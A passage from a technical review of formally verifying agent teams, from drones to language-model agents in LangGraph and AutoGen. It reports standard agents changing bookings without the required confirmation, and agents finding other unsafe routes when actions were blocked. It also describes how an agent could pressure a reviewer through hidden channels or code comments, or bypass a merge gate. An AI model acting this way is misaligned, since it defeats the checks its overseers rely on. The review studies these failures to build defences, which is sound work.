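Sirjani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model according to how well its states match the physical ones. If the states at the end of each logical time aren't enough, engineers can model each event separately. If that isn't enough either, they have to include details of the hardware, such as the time the bolt takes to close.

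A better design also makes the simple model more accurate. The controller could wait for a sensor to confirm that the door is locked before telling the train to move, and for another sensor to confirm that the train has stopped before unlocking the door. The physical order of events would then depend on the sensors rather than on how long each message takes.

### Proving what a robot decides

The drone models assume that every controller reads its exact position, and the aircraft model assumes perfect sensors. None of these models includes a camera or a program that recognises objects.

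Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid the need to model perception by proving a different kind of property. They consider autonomous systems in which a rational agent makes the high-level decisions. The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and a separate control system carries out its decisions. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove that the agent never believes that something bad is happening:

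- Usual safety property: □ ¬bad
- Property of the agent: □ B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes"

The model checker gives the agent every possible combination of perceptions, whether or not they could occur in reality. This takes a lot of computation, but the result doesn't depend on a model of the physical world. Where possible, the checker runs the agent's actual program, which is slower than checking a model of the program but avoids translation mistakes.

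Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search and rescue robots, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control. For systems with several agents, they checked one agent at a time and combined the results by logical deduction, as with contracts.

The guarantee rules out only actions that the robot believes are unsafe. If a dirty camera leads a robot to believe that the bridge is free, it can enter and cause a collision without violating the property. Engineers need separate evidence that the robot's beliefs are usually correct. They also need to show that its control system does what the agent orders, and models of continuous motion are useful for this.

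The two kinds of proof might complement each other in a drone team. Agent verification could prove that a drone decides to hover whenever it believes another is close, and a tool such as HybridSynchAADL could prove that hovering prevents a collision if the belief is correct. Engineers would still have to test the sensors to check whether the belief is accurate.

### The largest team and the longest flight

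The largest team in these proofs of safe continuous motion has five drones. With imprecise clocks, the proofs for that team cover 700 milliseconds in formation and 500 milliseconds when gathering. The longest proof for drones covers 900 milliseconds, with a team of two. The seven delivery drones were simulated making complete deliveries, and DRONA planned paths for 128 robots, but neither result is a proof of safe continuous motion.

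A 20-minute delivery flight has 12,000 rounds of 100 milliseconds, about 1,700 times as many as the longest proof for five drones covers. An inductive invariant could close this gap, as one did for the delivery drones' control logic. Extending the proofs round by round won't, since one more round can exceed the time limit. For a team that must avoid collisions, the invariant would have to guarantee that each drone always has enough room to stop, including room for the distance it can travel because of clock errors.

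## Can teams of language-model agents be verified this way?

The drone proofs relied on equations that predict how a drone moves. Companies also build teams of agents, programs in which a language model reads a situation, chooses an action and calls tools such as a code editor or a payment system. Nobody has equations that predict what a language model will write, so a proof about such a team has to hold without predicting the text.

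### Four ways to schedule a team

Developers usually build these teams with a framework, a software library that calls the models, passes messages between them and runs their tools. The schedule determines which form of execution a proof must cover.

| Schedule | Example | Form of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaking turns | Round-robin chat in Microsoft's AutoGen | Turn-taking |
| A coordinator picks the next speaker | Selector chat in AutoGen | One agent at a time, in no fixed order |
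| Parallel calls that must all finish before the next step | LangGraph | Lock-step |
| Free messaging | Agents that watch a shared code repository | Asynchronous |

Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes a selector chat, in which a language model reads the conversation and names the next speaker. By default, no agent speaks twice in a row, so five agents can take ten turns in 5 × 4⁹ = 1,310,720 orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. The proof is still easier than in the asynchronous case, because the agents' work never overlaps. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*, for a related framework, also describes random selection and handoffs along routes that developers define.

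These products change quickly. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that Microsoft has merged AutoGen into a newer product, and that explicit graphs are now the dominant way to build such teams. The nodes are model calls, tool calls or human checks, and the edges show which steps may follow which. This helps verification because the graph is already close to a transition system.

### Rounds in LangGraph

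In 1990, Leslie Valiant proposed bulk-synchronous computation as a common model for parallel computers. Work proceeds in rounds called supersteps. In each superstep, every processor computes with the data it has, sends its messages and waits at a barrier until all the others have finished. The messages become available in the next superstep. Google later used this model in Pregel, a system for computations on large graphs.

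LangGraph's runtime is named after Google's system. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, each step has three phases:

1. Plan: the runtime selects the nodes that subscribe to a channel updated in the previous step.
2. Execution: the selected nodes run in parallel, and none of them can see what the others write.
3. Update: the runtime writes all the results to the channels.

The run ends when there is nothing left to select or after a maximum number of steps. This is lock-step execution, except that nodes without new input do not run in that round. Because of the barrier, each round lasts as long as its slowest model call, which can take several times as long as the average call.

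Several nodes may write to the same channel in one round, so each channel has a rule for combining updates. Adding the updates gives the same result in any order, but keeping only the last one discards the rest.

The rounds don't control effects outside the channels. If two nodes send emails or change a database, those effects occur during the execution phase, in whatever order the calls finish. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) demonstrates such reordering in LangGraph's standard component for running tools, and removes it by adding a program that commits the effects in a fixed order.

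### The protocol and the text

Verifying a team of agents involves both its protocol and the text its models write. The protocol determines who may act, which tools they may call and when they need approval. It has a finite number of states, so the methods in the earlier sections apply to it. The text has no comparable specification.

The safest approach is to assume nothing about the text. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) treats each model call as an opaque action that returns some value of the right type. If the model has to answer "approve" or "reject", the proof covers both answers, just as the courier's strategy had to work against every move of its rival.

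For properties that need more than this, developers can write a contract for a node's output and have a program check it at run time. For example, code must pass its tests before the next node receives it. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) uses such checks in graphs without loops and proves that every run ends, because each node has a time limit and a limited number of retries. Five nodes, each allowed two minutes per attempt and two retries, take at most 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for people. But the results are only as reliable as the checks, since code can pass its tests and still fail in a case they omit.

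### A planner, a worker and a reviewer

Suppose three language models maintain a program. The planner writes a plan, the worker turns it into a change, and the reviewer reads the change and answers "approve" or "reject". A merge program, which is ordinary code, then applies the change. We want to prove this safety property:

□ (version k is applied ⇒ the reviewer approved version k earlier)

In the first design, the reviewer's answer sets a single flag, and the merge program applies the latest version if the flag says "approved". If the agents work at their own pace, this can happen:

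| Step | Latest version | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| The worker submits version 1 | 1 | Not approved |
| The reviewer starts reading version 1 | 1 | Not approved |
| The worker corrects a mistake and submits version 2 | 2 | Not approved |
| The reviewer approves what it read | 2 | Approved |
| The merge program applies the latest version | 2 | Approved |

Nobody has reviewed version 2. This is the same fault as at the bridge, where a robot entered based on an old reading. Language models take seconds or even minutes to write an answer, so the gap between reading and acting lasts that long. Khan calls this stale generation. In one of Khan's examples, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. The user then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent books the old date.

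Turn-taking fixes the first design. If the planner, the worker, the reviewer and the merge program each act in a separate round, the version can't change between the review and the merge.

Lock-step execution doesn't prevent unreviewed work from being marked as approved if the worker and the reviewer are active in the same round. The reviewer reads version 1 while the worker writes version 2, both results appear at the end of the round, and the merge program finds version 2 marked as approved. But this failure is reproducible, so a single test with an edit during the review would expose it.

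A better design lets the two work in parallel by recording which version each approval refers to:

- The framework gives the reviewer version k. If the answer is "approve", ordinary code adds k to a list.
- The merge program applies exactly version k, and only if k is on the list.

The proof is a short induction. The list is empty at the start, and only the first rule adds to it, so every version on the list has the reviewer's approval. The second rule then guarantees the property, whatever the three models write. Ordinary code fills in the version number because a model could get it wrong. The proof doesn't show that the approved change is good, because the reviewer might approve a bad one.

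The planner can also make an approval obsolete by revising the plan after the review. If changes must match the current plan, the approval has to include the plan's version as well.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a similar arrangement at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its agents coordinate through records on GitHub, without common rounds. Each approval applies to only one exact version, and approval for the test environment doesn't extend to production. Of five changes that reached this stage, three went to a test release and two stopped before the merge. In one case, a new commit invalidated the approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old test results. Five changes at the developers' own company are little evidence, and Pang and colleagues don't claim to have established general safety.

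They also admit that a race condition remains. Their program checks that the latest version has approval and then merges it, but another version can arrive between the two steps. Rounds prevent this if the worker can't submit anything while the merge program runs. A platform could also prevent it without rounds by comparing the versions and merging in one indivisible step.

*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, recommends that someone other than the author approve the latest version and that merge tools read the test result for that exact version. Only the second rule was in force during the study.

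Several decisions can be harmless separately but break a rule together, and naming versions doesn't prevent this. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) considers a system that may spend at most $100,000, in which an agent can spend $45,000. Suppose the system has already spent $20,000 and two such agents check the budget in the same round. Each sees enough money, so both spend, and the total reaches $110,000. If they take turns, the second agent sees that only $35,000 is left. If they run in lock-step, a program could also prevent the overspending by adding up all the requests before it releases any money.

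### Proofs about workflows and conversations

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks a workflow graph before the workflow runs. The tool extracts the graph from code written for four common frameworks and looks for defects such as dead ends. It also turns each temporal rule into a small automaton, then searches every combination of a graph node and an automaton state for a violation.

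Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each, and deliberately included defects. The tool found all the structural defects, including an endless loop in a round-robin brainstorming team. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. State explosion hardly arises because the tool tracks the position in the workflow and ignores the data.

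One of their rules shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The rule is labeled "Deploy approval", but its formula requires approval after deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval later satisfies it. A rule that requires earlier approval needs operators that refer to the past. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) provides them for agents on separate machines. Each agent evaluates a rule using only the events it could have learned about through messages, and the proof assistant Lean has confirmed that the monitor is correct.

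Bollig and colleagues prevent deadlocks through the design of their language. In one of their examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator processes whichever message arrives first, it can receive the result before the critique and get stuck. Developers therefore write one global description of the conversation, and a tool called ZipperGen derives each participant's program from it. ZipperGen adds control messages that indicate to the participants which branch the conversation has taken, so the orchestrator waits for a critique only when one is due.

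They proved in Lean that participants in such a conversation can never get stuck, for any number of participants and with unlimited queues. No algorithm can decide whether every protocol with unlimited queues has this property, but their language allows only protocols that do. The proof assumes that every loop ends and every model call returns.

A small experiment shows that a correct protocol does not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4.1 wrote ten programs that divide a calculation among three agents. All ten passed the checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six gave the right result, because the other four misapplied a rule about division by zero.

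*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces a protocol while the agent runs, using ideas from session types, which describe the permitted order of messages in a conversation. The library offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows in the current state, much as a shield blocks a robot's unsafe actions. Sikaroudi tested it on airline customer service, where an agent needs an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking, and instructed the simulated customers to push back with lines such as "just do it".

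| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. The zeros follow from the design, because the library and the evaluation use the same test for a "yes". That test is crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are more informative, especially since the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with violations in the first Haiku run. The bookings ended up as expected, so checking only the final state missed the broken rule.

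Other attempts to block unsafe actions have gone less well. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies. In one, 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Sikaroudi's agent may have done better because it could satisfy the rule by asking again. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty, so none of these percentages should be treated as strong evidence.

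Model checkers that explore different orders of events have so far covered only very small systems. Khan's models have two agents, at most two shared values and at most four operations. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines runs of up to 12 operations. *RECEIPT* (2026) models one agent operating a program that may exit between any two steps. Five of the seven properties it checks fail without the protocol's rules, and all seven hold with them. Such small models are useful for finding errors, because a fault like the one with the two versions needs only a few steps, but they don't establish that a team of a hundred agents is safe.

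### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should in principle produce the same text every time.

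In practice the output can vary, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions inside the model. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

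Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't make a model deterministic, and neither does lock-step execution. To replay a run exactly, developers have to store the models' outputs rather than call the models again. They also have to store the results of tool calls, people's answers, any clock readings or random numbers, and the order in which agents processed messages. ZipperGen keeps such a history in a database, so after a restart it continues from the stored results without asking a human for the same approval twice.

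The rest of the program must behave identically each time it runs. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which lets workflows survive crashes, requires nodes that run directly inside the workflow to be deterministic. Model calls belong in the other nodes, which run separately with their own time limits and retries.

External effects are harder to replay. If a machine crashes after it makes a payment but before it records the payment, it could pay again when it restarts. Pang and colleagues' agents therefore check whether an action has already taken effect before they repeat it.

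### Messages outside the model

All these proofs assume that the agents affect each other only through the channels in the model. Language-model agents are less likely than simple controllers to satisfy this assumption, because many can run code, edit files and use the internet. Any place that one agent can write to and another can read is a channel, even if nobody intended it as one.

Whether a hidden channel invalidates a proof depends on the property being proved. Suppose the worker and the reviewer secretly exchange messages. The merge program still applies only versions that the reviewer approved, so the property proved earlier still holds. But the worker might have persuaded the reviewer to approve anything, and the review would then no longer be an independent check. The worker could also do this without a hidden channel, by putting a message to the reviewer in a code comment.

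Independence properties are the most fragile. In another example from Bollig and colleagues, two models diagnose a patient separately before they compare their answers. Bollig and colleagues say that this independence is visible in the workflow and needs no enforcement at run time, which is true of the messages. But if both models can use the same notes file, one can read the other's diagnosis.

The proof about versions also fails if the worker can bypass the merge program and change the live code directly. Developers therefore have to give only the merge program the password or key needed to change that code. Instructions in a prompt aren't enough. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't enforce every prohibition at a level the agents can't reach. Xavier and colleagues assume that the framework executes the graph their tool extracted, and that any graph that changes during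 a run is checked again.

### Does taking turns cost speed or quality?

Taking turns can slow a team down. Suppose a planner needs 20 seconds, three workers need 60 seconds each and a reviewer needs 30. If everyone takes turns, the job takes 230 seconds. If the workers run in parallel and wait for each other at a barrier, it takes 110.

No study seems to have run the same team with and without turns and measured both speed and quality. Khan's experiments come closest. They compare unprotected agents with agents that lock shared data, so that only one at a time can read it, generate an answer and write the result. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate timing test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, any delay was too small to distinguish from normal variation in response times.

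Khan also tested a method that lets agents work in parallel and discards results based on outdated data. It used about 8 per cent more tokens on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. This could be more efficient than strict turns when conflicts are rare, but frequent conflicts would make the agents repeatedly discard minutes of work.

An agent that speaks later can build on earlier answers but can also repeat their mistakes, so quality could improve or suffer. The risk of repeating mistakes is presumably why the two diagnosing models start separately. Sikaroudi's results don't settle whether quality improves, because they concern a single agent and the order of its actions.
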